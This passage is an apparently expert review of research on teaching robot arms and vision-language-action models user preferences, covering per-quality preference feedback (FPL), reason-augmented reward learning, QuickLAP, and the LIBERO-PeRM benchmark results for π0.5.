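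So the study gives good evidence that talking is less tiring than working through dozens of pairs, but much weaker evidence that it is less tiring than a short questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues argue that questionnaires do not scale, because researchers have to write new questions for every new ability or situation. That work falls on the researchers, though, and a language model could probably draft the questions. Their own system also needs someone to list the settings and allowed values in advance. If a user complains that the arm is noisy, for example, none of the three trees has a setting for noise.

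A stronger argument for natural language is that people can say what matters to them and leave out the rest, which the system then has to fill in. Participants' feedback ranged from 4 to 226 words, and a person cannot say much about three settings over a whole meal in four words.

### What the checks covered

Three occupational therapists, with an average of six years' experience, rated the model's reasoning for each participant on three questions. On 28 of the 30 items (93.3%), their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Shankar and colleagues report that the ratings were also high. The therapists objected that the model misused some terms, for example by calling a feature of the robot's hardware an environmental factor. They also wanted the system to anticipate more of the user's needs, for example by adjusting settings based on a diagnosis before the user complained.

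Interviews with 21 people who need help with eating suggest that such foresight would work for only some preferences. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) conducted the interviews before building the feeding robot described in *FEAST*. A therapist could have predicted that one person, who had a tracheostomy (a breathing tube in the neck), would need to eat slowly. But a diagnosis would not reveal that another person wanted the robot to choose each bite during social meals, or that a third felt that pressing a switch and waiting took away their control.

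Two experts then traced all 42 preferences that the model had inferred and found that the trees correctly reflected every one. That is an excellent result, but the sample is small, and a process that lost 7% of preferences on average would still get all 42 right about one time in 20. The experts' check also doesn't cover whether the model interpreted the user's remark correctly. If the model wrongly concluded that a frightened user needed turning space, a tree that reproduced this mistake would still count as correct.

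To test the judge, Shankar and colleagues made 360 altered policies by inserting structural faults into approved trees. The judge's scores were right 96.94% of the time. The average error was 0.0306 points, which matches the 3.06% of scores that were wrong, so each wrong score was off by one point.

Participants also reviewed the rules made from their own feedback. This method improves on the TidyBot and ICLHF evaluations, in which people judged how well a robot followed somebody else's preference. The participants mostly found the speed, notifications and distance appropriate, understood what the robot would do and were willing to use it. The therapists reviewed the same rules and found them safe and faithful to what the participants had asked for.

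However, nobody ran the rules on a robot. A participant could approve "high" as a standoff distance without seeing where that would put the robot, or whether it could still set down a plate within reach. The study therefore measured whether participants approved of the rules as described, but did not test whether a robot following them would satisfy their preferences.

Shankar and colleagues also did not compare their rules with the results of the other two methods. They explain that fatigue left the comparison data incomplete, and that questionnaires produce separate values for each situation while their system produces general rules. The first reason does not apply to the questionnaire, which participants finished in about four minutes. The second problem seems solvable, because the researchers could look up what each tree prescribes in the questionnaire's seven situations and count how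 often it matches the participant's answer. Disagreements would show which situations to examine further, though not which method was wrong.

The study also leaves out people who can neither speak nor type, including some of those who most need an assistive robot. The system handled small speech-recognition errors when participants had mildly slurred speech, but severe speech impairments could cause errors that carry through every later step.

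### When users live with the rules

Jenamani and colleagues tested spoken and typed requests on a robot during six meals in the homes of two people with limited mobility. GPT-4o translates each request into changes to the robot's settings, and conventional software checks that the changes are allowed. The users, who were also co-authors and knew the system well, reported low workloads, averaging 22 and 7 on a scale of 0 to 100, but researchers still had to step in 18 times.

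At one meal, a user asked to press a button to signal the end of a sip. GPT-4o also applied the change to food and face wipes. The checks didn't detect the mistake because every new setting was allowed. The user noticed it in the robot's summary of the change, asked the robot some questions, and after several attempts got a separate rule for each tool. The trees in the paralysis study could contain the same kind of error, and a user who could only read them would have fewer chances to notice it.

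A robot can apply a preference correctly and still disappoint the user. The same user, eating with company, set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing automatically, but found this too short. "I kept watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation," the user said, and planned to set a much longer wait next time.

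## Comparing robot movements on speed, care and other named qualities

A user can lengthen a robot's waiting time by asking for a bigger number, but no number controls how gently a vision-language-action model (VLA) sets down a plate. To change that, developers have to fine-tune the network using people's judgements of complete movements. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), which Torne and colleagues introduced in June 2026, adapts RLHF to real robot arms by collecting those judgements one quality at a time.

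One example is a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two annotators may well disagree about which attempt is better overall, but the second is clearly better on hygiene.

However, people agree about overall quality fairly often. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), a method of evaluating robots, three annotators watched 200 pairs of videos from each of two sets of tasks and chose the better video in each pair. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one set and 80.0% in the other, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. A third of the pairs compared a success with a failure, which is an easy choice. Even if the annotators agreed on all of those, they must have agreed on about two thirds of the rest. They also had a list of things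 to look for, including smoothness and force, which probably helped them agree. Torne and colleagues make their claim about long tasks, where an attempt has more chances to go well in one respect and badly in another.

Agreement between annotators can also be misleading. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps people compare robot videos. It reports, from a preparatory study with 12 people, that viewers may overlook less noticeable features and form biased criteria. Three annotators might agree about the toast because they all saw it fall and none noticed the fingers.

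### One score for each quality

In FPL, an annotator watches recordings of two attempts side by side. For each quality, such as speed or hygiene, the annotator marks one attempt as better or the two as equal. In the toast task, annotators typed in their own qualities. In most other tasks, the researchers fixed the list in advance, so the method was only partly freeform.

The toast annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, about five per pair, under 41 labels. Many of the labels mean nearly the same thing, and Torne and colleagues group all 41 into six topics, including plating quality, hygiene and speed. Each of these judgements took a little over half as long as a single overall judgement, because the annotator watched the videos once and answered several questions. Making five of them for a pair still took nearly three times as long as making one overall judgement.

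The reward model starts from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text. It receives the camera images from one attempt and a question about the attempt's score on one quality, such as hygiene. It produces a score at each moment and adds up the scores. Because the question includes the name of the quality, the same network can score every quality.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry penalty from ordinary RLHF, added up over the qualities the annotator judged:

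$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \ln \sigma\big(r_k(\text{better on } k) - r_k(\text{worse on } k)\big).$$

Here $k$ indexes the qualities and $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$. The better attempt can differ between qualities. If the annotator rates the attempts equal on a quality, that judgement is excluded.

Suppose the annotator prefers the spatula attempt on hygiene and the finger attempt on plating. For hygiene, the reward model currently scores the spatula attempt 1 and the finger attempt −1. The gap is 2, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and the penalty is 0.13. For plating, it scores the finger attempt 0.5 and the spatula attempt 0, so the probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and the penalty is 0.47. The total penalty is 0.60. Training widens both gaps, but the gradient is about three times as large for the plating gap because the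 model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability there.

Now suppose there is only an overall score, and half the annotators choose each attempt. The reward model's penalty is lowest when it gives both attempts the same score, and even then it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per judgement. More annotators with the same split would not change this. The reward model would learn that the attempts are about equally good, but nothing about fingers or dropped toast.

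### Training the robot without endless new attempts

Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Torne and colleagues rule out for real robots, needs a new batch of attempts after each policy update because the old attempts came from an earlier version of the policy. If each attempt took a minute and training needed 100,000 attempts (an invented figure), one robot arm would have to run nonstop for 69 days. Torne and colleagues used 128 to 400 robot attempts per real-world task.

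FPL needs so few because it reuses them. The reward model scores every stored attempt on every quality, and the software adds those scores to the attempt's instruction. For example, an instruction might be to put the toast on the plate with speed 0.5 and hygiene −2.1. Torne and colleagues then fine-tune a VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, to reproduce each attempt when given the matching instruction. Bad attempts are useful too, because the network learns from them what a low score looks like. To get a clean and careful movement, the user or developer asks for high scores on hygiene and care.

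The new policy makes further attempts, annotators compare them, and training starts again. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first checked whether it made each fold. Once it folded reliably, the annotator compared wrinkles and how well the edges lined up.

The scores in the instruction are relative to the stored attempts. A hygiene score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of those attempts. If the robot had touched the toast in every attempt, it would still touch the toast when asked for the highest hygiene. The reason is again that scores from the Bradley-Terry model have no fixed zero. Someone also has to choose which scores to request, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation. High scores on every quality may describe a movement the robot cannot make.

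### What the robots did better

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four real tasks with a Franka arm, using 20 rollouts for each method. The table gives the average scores.

| Training method | Laying a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into the right bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
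| Overall judgements, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall judgements, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, which imitates successful attempts. The average gain is 30 points when FPL is compared with the best rival on each task. The cube task favours FPL by design, because it tests whether a policy can aim for whichever of three bowls the user requests, and a policy with a single overall score cannot take that request as input. Excluding the cube task reduces the 38-point gain to 33 points, which is still large.

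The fourth row matters most for the toast argument. FPL gets several judgements from each pair, so it might do better simply because it has more data. Torne and colleagues therefore collected extra pairs for the overall method until it had about as many judgements as FPL. For the shorts, matching the number would have taken too long, but they still spent more time on the overall method than on FPL. The extra judgements raised the overall method's average by one point. With toast, policies trained on overall judgements did worse than plain imitation, as one would expect if the labels contradicted each other.

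The simulated results are more mixed. In object rearrangement, a robot has to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and the overall method in 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 percentage points over three training runs, so the difference may be chance. A third version kept FPL's separate scores but averaged them, and used the average to decide how strongly the policy should imitate each attempt. It succeeded in only 18% of attempts. The overall method used just one score, but wrote it into the instruction as FPL does. On this task, the way the policy used the scores therefore mattered far more than the number of qualities scored.

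In the other simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. Its demonstrations included fast and slow movements to the left peg, but only slow ones to the right. FPL combined a high score for speed with a high score for the right peg, which is possible only with separate scores, and put the nut there faster than any demonstration had. When the researchers set the same policy to target the left peg, it succeeded every time. The overall method reached the left peg in 97% of attempts, but FPL took about 36% less time.

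### Why success alone taught robots to drop plates

An obvious alternative is to ignore preferences and train the robot on whatever works. The method in the table's second row adds successful attempts to the demonstrations and trains the robot to imitate both, so no one has to make comparisons.

When laying the table, robots trained this way put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. A plate that falls the last few centimetres into its proper position still counts as a success, so the robot learns to copy the drop. If developers counted only perfect attempts as successes, the robot would have very little to learn from, because it rarely places two plates, a cup and cutlery without a mistake. Counting imperfect attempts gives it more examples, but it also learns the mistakes in them.

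However, the success-only approach is easier to scale up. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings, covering 21 types of robot, without asking people for additional comparisons. Instead, software ranked a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a video running forwards above one that is partly rewound, and a robot doing the requested task above one doing something else. In several uses, policies trained with this model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best competing model.

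These comparisons teach the model how far a task has progressed, but hardly anything about how the robot carries it out. Liang and colleagues reduce every attempt in a comparison to eight images so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality. That makes sense for judging progress, but length matters to a user who wants the table laid quickly. Eight images could also easily miss the moment when a plate falls.

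People can also supply the success signal by intervening. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an operator watched a VLA work and took over when it got into difficulty. The method labels the ten steps before each takeover undesirable and the operator's corrections desirable. It then makes the desirable actions more likely, and the undesirable ones less likely, than they were under the previous version of the policy, with a penalty for straying too far from that version.

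This avoids a difficulty with comparing single actions on a robot. A text model can generate two responses to the same prompt, but a robot that has knocked over a block cannot return to exactly the same situation and try a different action. Xia and colleagues therefore label each action as good or bad on its own instead of comparing pairs.

Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%. On a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, it rose from 65% to 85% (13 to 17 successes in 20 trials). Imitating the corrections without marking the mistakes gave 39.0% in simulation and left the real arm at 65%, so the marked mistakes were useful for training.

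Despite its name, Action Preference Optimization was tested only on task success. An operator might well take over because the arm is passing too close to somebody's face, but the method has no way to record what was wrong, so it would mark those ten steps the same way as it would for a badly aimed piece.

### Whose preferences the robot learned

Torne and colleagues do not state how many annotators compared the attempts or whether any came from outside the team. According to their list of contributions, three of the researchers worked on the real-world experiments, including collecting data and preferences. They mainly report success rates and completion times, not ratings from people who had no part in the training.

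The results therefore show that a robot can learn named qualities from people who know the project well, but not whether a stranger watching the finished robot would call it careful. It would be fairly easy to test this by showing new people unlabelled videos from FPL and its rivals and asking about each quality. The table-laying score of 0.94 cannot be a share of 20 pass-or-fail attempts, so it presumably gives credit for parts of the job. It combines what the robot did with how well it did it, and readers can't separate the two from the number alone.

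Using a single judge is reasonable when the aim is narrower. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. One expert rated the thickness of the peel for every half-second of movement and scored the appearance of each whole peel, following a fixed set of rules. Training on a weighted sum of these ratings improved performance by up to 40%. Lin and colleagues say they are teaching one fixed idea of a good peel, not the preferences of different users. Combining the qualities into a single number causes less trouble with one judge and one set of rules, because the expert has already decided how to trade them off.

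A household has no such expert. One person may want the table laid quickly, while another may want the plates handled gently. FPL could in principle serve both with the same policy by requesting different scores. Torne and colleagues showed that a policy could switch between bowls and pegs this way, which is easy to check, but they did not test it with users who disagreed. FPL also fixes the list of qualities before it trains the policy, so a user who cares about a quality not on the list, such as noise, would have to wait for the policy to be retrained.

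### Adding a reason to each choice

Annotators could also make an overall choice and explain it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the annotator always prefers the large one. The reward model can fit these choices perfectly by giving red boxes higher scores. It may then favor the small box when that box is red and the large one is blue.

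The method, called ReCouPLe, turns the stated reason ("the box is larger") into a list of numbers $\psi$ and the attempt into a list $\phi$. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

If $\psi$ is $(1, 0)$ and $\phi$ is $(3, 2)$, the first part is $(3, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 2)$. During training, the first part has to account for the annotator's choice. In the stricter of two versions, the remainders of the two attempts should earn the same reward, so if redness ends up in the remainder, it cannot determine which attempt scores higher.

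Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated cubes. They trained a reward model on one task in which the larger cube was always red and another in which it was always blue, then swapped the colours. For picking up the larger cube, the model ranked 60% of the swapped pairs correctly without reasons and 82% with them. From camera images, its accuracy without reasons was only 16.7%, which means it usually chose by colour and picked the wrong cube. Reasons raised this to 70.7%, and to 96% with four training tasks. In one version of the test, however, accuracy on pulling the larger cube was slightly lower with the stricter method than without reasons.

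Annotators would not need to explain every choice. With the original, non-visual data and reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking was still 78.3%. But software generated both the choices and the reasons, and its reasons were always the true ones, whereas people often give the first reason that comes to mind. A reason also explains only why the winner won. An annotator who prefers the spatula attempt "because it is more hygienic" leaves out that the toast fell on the floor, which FPL would record as a loss on plating.

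The result was less clear when people gave the reasons. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of routes in a two-dimensional driving simulator. Annotators chose a route and ticked reasons such as safe clearance or a shorter path. Three judges then compared routes from the trained policies without knowing which policy had produced each one.

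In the runs that gave the learned reward more weight, the judges preferred the policy's routes 23.1% of the time when it had learned from choices alone and 66.6% when it had also learned from reasons. The researchers also tried penalizing rewards that were very large or jumped from one moment to the next. With that penalty, the judges preferred the policy's routes 81.8% of the time without reasons and 80.0% with them. The reasons may therefore have helped partly by steadying an erratic reward model, which the penalty did just as well. Nayak and colleagues call the version without reasons a strong alternative.

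### Pushing and talking at the same time

A person standing next to a robot can also push it mid-movement and say why. The explanation helps because a single push changes several things at once. For example, steering a car away from a traffic cone also moves it out of the centre of its lane, so without an explanation the car may learn that the driver dislikes the centre of the lane.

*QuickLAP* uses the remark to sort this out. The robot gives each feature of its path, such as distance from cones or position in the lane, a weight that represents how much the user cares about it. When the user intervenes, a language model reads the remark and a description of what the push changed. It decides which features the user means, how far to shift each weight, and how confident it is. The new information then changes each weight by

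$$\frac{v}{\lambda v + 1}\,\Delta\Phi + \frac{1}{\lambda v + 1}\,\mu,$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change the push made to that feature, $\mu$ is the shift the language model proposes, $v$ is the uncertainty of the remark and $\lambda$ is the robot's resistance to changing that weight.

Let $\lambda$ be 1. If the user says "stay away from the cones", the remark is clear, so $v$ might be 0.1. The push then counts for 0.09 and the remark for 0.91. If the user only shouts "careful!", $v$ might be 10, and the proportions reverse. For features the user did not mean, $\lambda$ is large, so neither the push nor the remark has much effect on what the car learns about them. This keeps the car from learning to avoid the centre of the lane.

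The researchers first tested the method with simulated users on two tasks: moving a robot arm around a block and driving a car in four road scenes. In the arm test, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and remarks. Using only the language model's proposed shift gave about the same error, 0.043, although the model still had a description of the push. A pilot study of the arm task with 12 experts showed a similar pattern.

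The push became more useful with ordinary people. In a driving simulator with a real steering wheel, 15 non-experts often made remarks such as "move to the right lane", which matched none of the robot's features exactly. Combining pushes with language gave a significantly lower error than using either alone. The combined method also handled one participant telling the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and another saying "coin" for "cone".

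Participants also ranked the combined method highest and found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable, perhaps because talking while steering takes effort. However, before each test, the researchers had shown them the driving they were supposed to teach. The low error therefore shows that people could convey a preference they had been given, but not how well the method would work for someone still working out, while steering, how close to the cone is too close.

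## Testing whether robots follow preferences or only finish tasks

The table-laying score that Torne and colleagues reported combined what the robot did with how it did it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks with one score for finishing a task and a separate score for satisfying a preference stated with it. The benchmark builds on LIBERO, an older one in which a simulated arm moves mugs, bowls and groceries.

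A high score on LIBERO itself is weak evidence that a robot follows instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that a vision-language-action model (VLA) called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with blank instructions as with normal ones on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. Its success fell significantly only on the group with the longest tasks. Similarly, *LangForce* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, a model that never received instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that did. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so a model could usually infer the task from the camera image alone. The image reveals much less about how the user wants the task done, such as whether to hold a mug by its handle.

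### Motion, skill and user profile

The benchmark's 37 individual preferences fall into three types:

- Motion preferences (8) concern how the arm travels, such as speeding up or keeping away from the stove.
- Skill preferences (14) concern how the robot handles an object, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing something instead of lifting it.
- User-profile preferences (15) concern which objects or places suit a particular person, such as someone who prefers dairy products or keeps food and drink in the upper drawer.

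Li, Tang and colleagues kept only preferences that people can put into words, that software can measure, and that leave the goal of the task unchanged. Some are strange, since few households want a robot that throws things instead of placing them, or rotates them on the way. But strange preferences are useful in a test because a robot is unlikely to satisfy them by accident. The rule about boxes and cylinders in the ICLHF experiments is useful for the same reason.

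To train and test robots on these preferences, the researchers needed recordings of the same task with and without each one. For example, the task might be to put a white mug on the left-hand plate, and the preference might be to pick up the mug by its handle. A person first demonstrates the new skill once. A language model (the researchers used Claude and Gemini) then adjusts the scene if necessary, for example by finding a free spot for an extra object. From the ordinary plan and the preference, it writes a new plan as a list of skills and objects, and notes which steps the preference requires or forbids. The simulator runs the new plan, and if the robot collides with something, misses the goal or violates the preference, the language model gets a description of the failure and tries again.

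The result is a pair of demonstrations that differ in how the robot does the task. Software scores speed, acceleration and height from the recorded path, while vision-language models check images for details such as where the gripper touched the mug. Human reviewers also checked samples of the demonstrations and their labels. The reviewers disagreed on 11.8% of the samples at first and re-examined those together.

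### Why 25% does not mean one request in four

Each attempt gets a satisfaction label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, which counts only if the robot finishes the task. Over $N$ attempts, the satisfaction score is

$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n d_n,$$

where $g_n$ is 1 if attempt $n$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $d_n$ is its label. Suppose the robot makes four attempts at the mug task, with labels of 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 1, but drops the mug in the last. Its success rate is 75%. Its satisfaction score is $(1 + 3/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 50\%$, because the perfect grip in the last attempt earns nothing.

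Li, Tang and colleagues tested six VLAs that had no training on these preferences. The best was π0.5, the model that Torne and colleagues had fine-tuned to plate toast. It completed all the tasks with skill preferences but scored only 25% on satisfaction. With motion preferences, it completed 97.5% of the tasks and scored 24.4% on satisfaction.

The simplest explanation for the 25% satisfaction score is that nearly every finished task got the lowest label above zero, not that one request in four was satisfied. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average label of a finished task, which is exactly 1/4 for both types of preference. Li, Tang and colleagues also conclude that π0.5 completed the tasks while ignoring the preferences. Some models did worse, such as OpenVLA-OFT, which finished 64.1% of the skill tasks but scored 3.2% on satisfaction, for an average label of 0.05.

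The altered scenes were not to blame, since π0.5 completed 97.6% of tasks in them when nobody stated a preference.

User-profile preferences change which object the robot should pick up. A robot that handles a mug the wrong way can still put it on the plate, but one that picks up its usual object when the user wants dairy fails the task as well as the preference. For each of the six models, the success and satisfaction scores on this type were identical, and π0.5 scored 19.1% on both. That score shows that π0.5 rarely delivered the right object, but it does not show how often the robot failed by choosing the wrong object and how often by mishandling the right one.

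### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of all three types together. The table shows its scores on familiar tasks in familiar scenes before and after fine-tuning.

| Type of preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100.0% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
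| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| All | 66.7% | 37.9% | 85.0% | 82.5% |

After fine-tuning, the average label of a finished task was about 0.97, so when the robot finished a task, it nearly always did it the way the user wanted. But it failed more often than before on the motion and skill tasks. Picking up a mug by its handle, for example, is harder than grabbing it anywhere, and the original π0.5 had mostly not attempted it.

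The improvement depended heavily on how the scene was arranged. When the researchers kept the tasks and preferences but rearranged the scenes, success fell to 37.5% and satisfaction to 28.4%. Most of the loss came from unfinished tasks, although the average satisfaction label for finished tasks also fell, to about 0.76. With the total held at 2,250 demonstrations, spreading them over five layouts worked better than using two layouts with more demonstrations of each. Scores for a different task in a new layout stayed low even with more data.

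A household robot also has to work for people who have no preference. After fine-tuning on ordinary LIBERO tasks and then on preferences, π0.5 completed only 52.3% of tasks without a stated preference. Mixing the two kinds of training data raised this to 91.0%. But it also reduced success on tasks with motion preferences to 66.9%, from 90.0% with preference training alone, so developers would have to decide which loss matters more.

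### Keeping a preference while learning a new task

A robot that has learned to grasp objects low may lose that preference when developers train it on something else. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*. They trained a vision-language-action model on simulated tasks whose instructions included a choice between two options, such as grasping an object low or high, or placing it in the centre or the corner. On a new task, the model followed the placement choice 80% of the time and the grasp choice 88% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had ignored the request. However, it often failed to complete the new task.

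They then fine-tuned the VLA on 100 demonstrations of the new task, which included both options in equal numbers, but the instructions no longer mentioned which one the robot was using. Success on the grasping task rose from 85% to 95%, but the VLA went back to ignoring the request, following the grasp choice 50% of the time and the placement choice 52%.

To prevent this, Hong and colleagues trained the same network to watch a demonstration and name the preference it shows. A frozen copy of the network then labelled the new demonstrations, and they trained the VLA on these. The VLA followed the placement choice 83% of the time and the grasp choice 90%. When they shuffled the labels among the demonstrations, these rates fell to 50% and 55%, so the benefit came from matching words to movements, not from the extra words.

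The method also worked on a real robot arm. After learning to choose between direct and bank shots at air hockey, the arm took the requested type of shot at billiards in 17 of 20 attempts. In another task, it pushed a bowl past an obstacle at the requested distance in all 20 attempts. A comparison policy fine-tuned without labels followed the request in 21 of 40 attempts across the two tasks. However, the new demonstrations must include the behaviour that the user will ask for, and someone must set the list of choices in advance.

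### Combining and separating preferences

People usually have more than one preference at a time. Li, Tang and colleagues trained a policy on each preference in a pair separately, then tested it on both at once. It finished the task and satisfied both preferences in 25.0% of attempts, compared with a 58.3% success rate on the conditions it was trained on.

Hong and colleagues report a much higher figure for release height and placement together. Their policy followed both in 93.8% of attempts and also finished the task in 88.8%. But its training had included all four combinations of height (low or high) and placement (centre or corner), so it never had to combine preferences that had appeared only separately in training.

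Their results also show a weakness in the LIBERO-PeRM formula. Before training on the new task, the same policy followed both preferences in 62.5% of attempts, finished the task in 33.8%, and did both in 29.4%. A score that counts preferences only in finished tasks would be close to 29.4%, and would miss more than half of the attempts in which the policy followed both preferences. π0.5's 28.4% in rearranged scenes may likewise be low partly because the robot held many mugs correctly and then dropped them.

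The policy did worse at separating preferences than at combining them. In the separation test, it learned one preference alone and that preference together with a second, then had to satisfy the second alone. As an invented example, suppose a robot has practised holding a mug by the handle, and holding it by the handle while moving slowly. A person could work out what "move slowly" adds and do it with any grip. The policy finished 37.5% of the tasks but scored 0.0% on satisfaction, so every finished task had a label of zero. It had apparently learned the pair as one behaviour, without learning which words went with which part.

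### When a request conflicts with itself

Some preferences on the benchmark's list, such as "speed up" and "slow down", conflict because a robot cannot follow both in one movement. In these cases, the scoring software counts whichever preference the robot satisfied better, so a robot can get full marks by following one and ignoring the other. Even so, satisfaction was only 47.8%, compared with 63.4% for preferences without a conflict. The policy did not strongly favour one preference over the other.

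A preference can also conflict with the task. In these cases, the policy completed the task and violated the preference in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference and violated the task in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. (These shares match 8, 7 and 9 attempts out of 24, so the difference between the first two may be a single attempt.)

The 37.5% is weak evidence that the robot noticed the contradiction and refused to act. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared each attempt at an impossible or contradictory task with the same model's attempt at the valid version. When a model had completed the valid version but failed the other, its arm often still approached the original object along much the same path at first, which the paper calls failed persistence. When instructions contradicted themselves, π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of attempts, almost the same as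 the 95.0% for valid instructions.

Warning the models to check for contradictions first did not reliably help. The completion rate of one older model, π0-FAST, fell by 20.8 percentage points on the conflicting tasks but by 38.8 points on the valid ones, so the warning mainly made it worse at completing tasks.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Li, Tang and colleagues chose preferences that software can score, which excludes many of the ones people care about. A user might want a robot to seem unhurried, or to stay quiet while the baby sleeps. The simulator can count steps and find the point where the gripper touched the mug, but it has no measure for whether a movement unnerved somebody. The preferences are also fixed and arrive as words, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can learn them from a user over time. (It does include some indirectly worded requests, which come later.)

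The rule that a task always takes priority over a conflicting preference is also debatable. It is reasonable if a user asks for soup and would like it to arrive quickly. It is less reasonable if the user tells the robot to keep away from the stove and then to put a pan on it, since the user may have forgotten that the stove is hot. Many people would want the robot to stop and ask, but a robot that did so would score zero for not finishing the task. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a scoring convention and that they do not test when a robot should ask for guidance.

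The only human judgments came from a survey of 15 participants. On average, they scored the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for how plausible they were in a home, and the training demonstrations 9.11 for how closely they resembled what a person would do. User-profile preferences scored lowest for plausibility, at 7.73. The participants did not judge π0.5's attempts, and the tests involved neither a real robot nor people who held the preferences.

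### Too few examples or too little understanding

The scores before fine-tuning seem to reflect mostly a lack of examples. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer model from the same company, says that π0.5 and its predecessors received only a short description of the task with each recording. It adds that when a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore the instruction in that scene. If nearly all the recordings of mugs come with "put the mug on the plate", nothing in training connects the word "handle" with a different movement.

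Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested this explanation by changing only the text. They first had a vision-language model write corrections for failed attempts by existing VLAs, then reran each attempt with its correction. They also reran the attempts with the corrections reversed, for example by replacing "right" with "left". Three general-purpose VLAs recovered from 12.8% of failures with the correct versions and 11.8% with the reversed ones, so the content of the corrections made almost no difference.

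The researchers then added sentences to 43,771 robot recordings to describe how the robot moved in each part, leaving the movements unchanged. VLAs trained on these recordings moved in the direction of a correction in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% for VLAs trained on the original instructions and 50% by chance. Since better captions alone produced this improvement, the original failure probably wasn't due to a lack of understanding.

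But the captions helped only with the kind of instruction they contained, which was mostly directions of movement. When Park and colleagues asked the same VLAs to grasp a carrot by its green or orange end, the VLAs chose the requested end in 35.3% of successful attempts, no better than chance. In another task, an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot, and the instruction named the open side. The VLAs completed this task in 20.8% of attempts, but the gripper passed over the barrier in every completed attempt.

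A lack of examples is a good explanation for the 25% that π0.5 scored before training. It is a weaker explanation for the 0% on separating two preferences, because the policy had examples of both and still couldn't use one without the other. If understanding a preference means being able to apply it in a new combination or a new room, these robots showed little understanding even after training. The tests measure only movement, so they can't show whether the language part of the network failed to interpret the words or the part that controls the arm failed to use them.

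Better-chosen examples might still narrow the gap. Li, Tang and colleagues found that adding demonstrations without a preference, in the same scenes, improved learning even when the number of layouts stayed the same. With both versions in the training data, the scene no longer determines the movement, so the network has to use the words. π0.7 takes this further by training on more detailed instructions and on labels for speed, quality and mistakes. It was much better than π0.5 at following instructions that conflicted with its usual behaviour, such as putting rubbish in the bin for dishes. Li, Tang and colleagues did not test π0.7, so its scores on combining and separating preferences are unknown.

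## Testing whether robots understand everyday requests

*The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) opens with an imaginary example in which someone asks a household robot to clear the table so that they can work there. The robot freezes, although it has already learned to pick up cups and move plates. It succeeds when the person instead says, "Pick up the white mug and place it in the bin." Real VLAs also have trouble with indirect requests, and tests like LIBERO-PeRM can miss this because their instructions usually spell out the task.

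Xu and Wu first had people watch demonstrations of tasks and write down how they would ask another person to do them. They then gave three robot policies controlled versions of such requests to find out which omissions caused failures. In both parts, they treated a task as a series of events, each with an action, an object and a destination. For example, putting a banana and an apple in a bowl is two events.

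### Measuring what a request leaves out

The wording of a request can vary in three ways:

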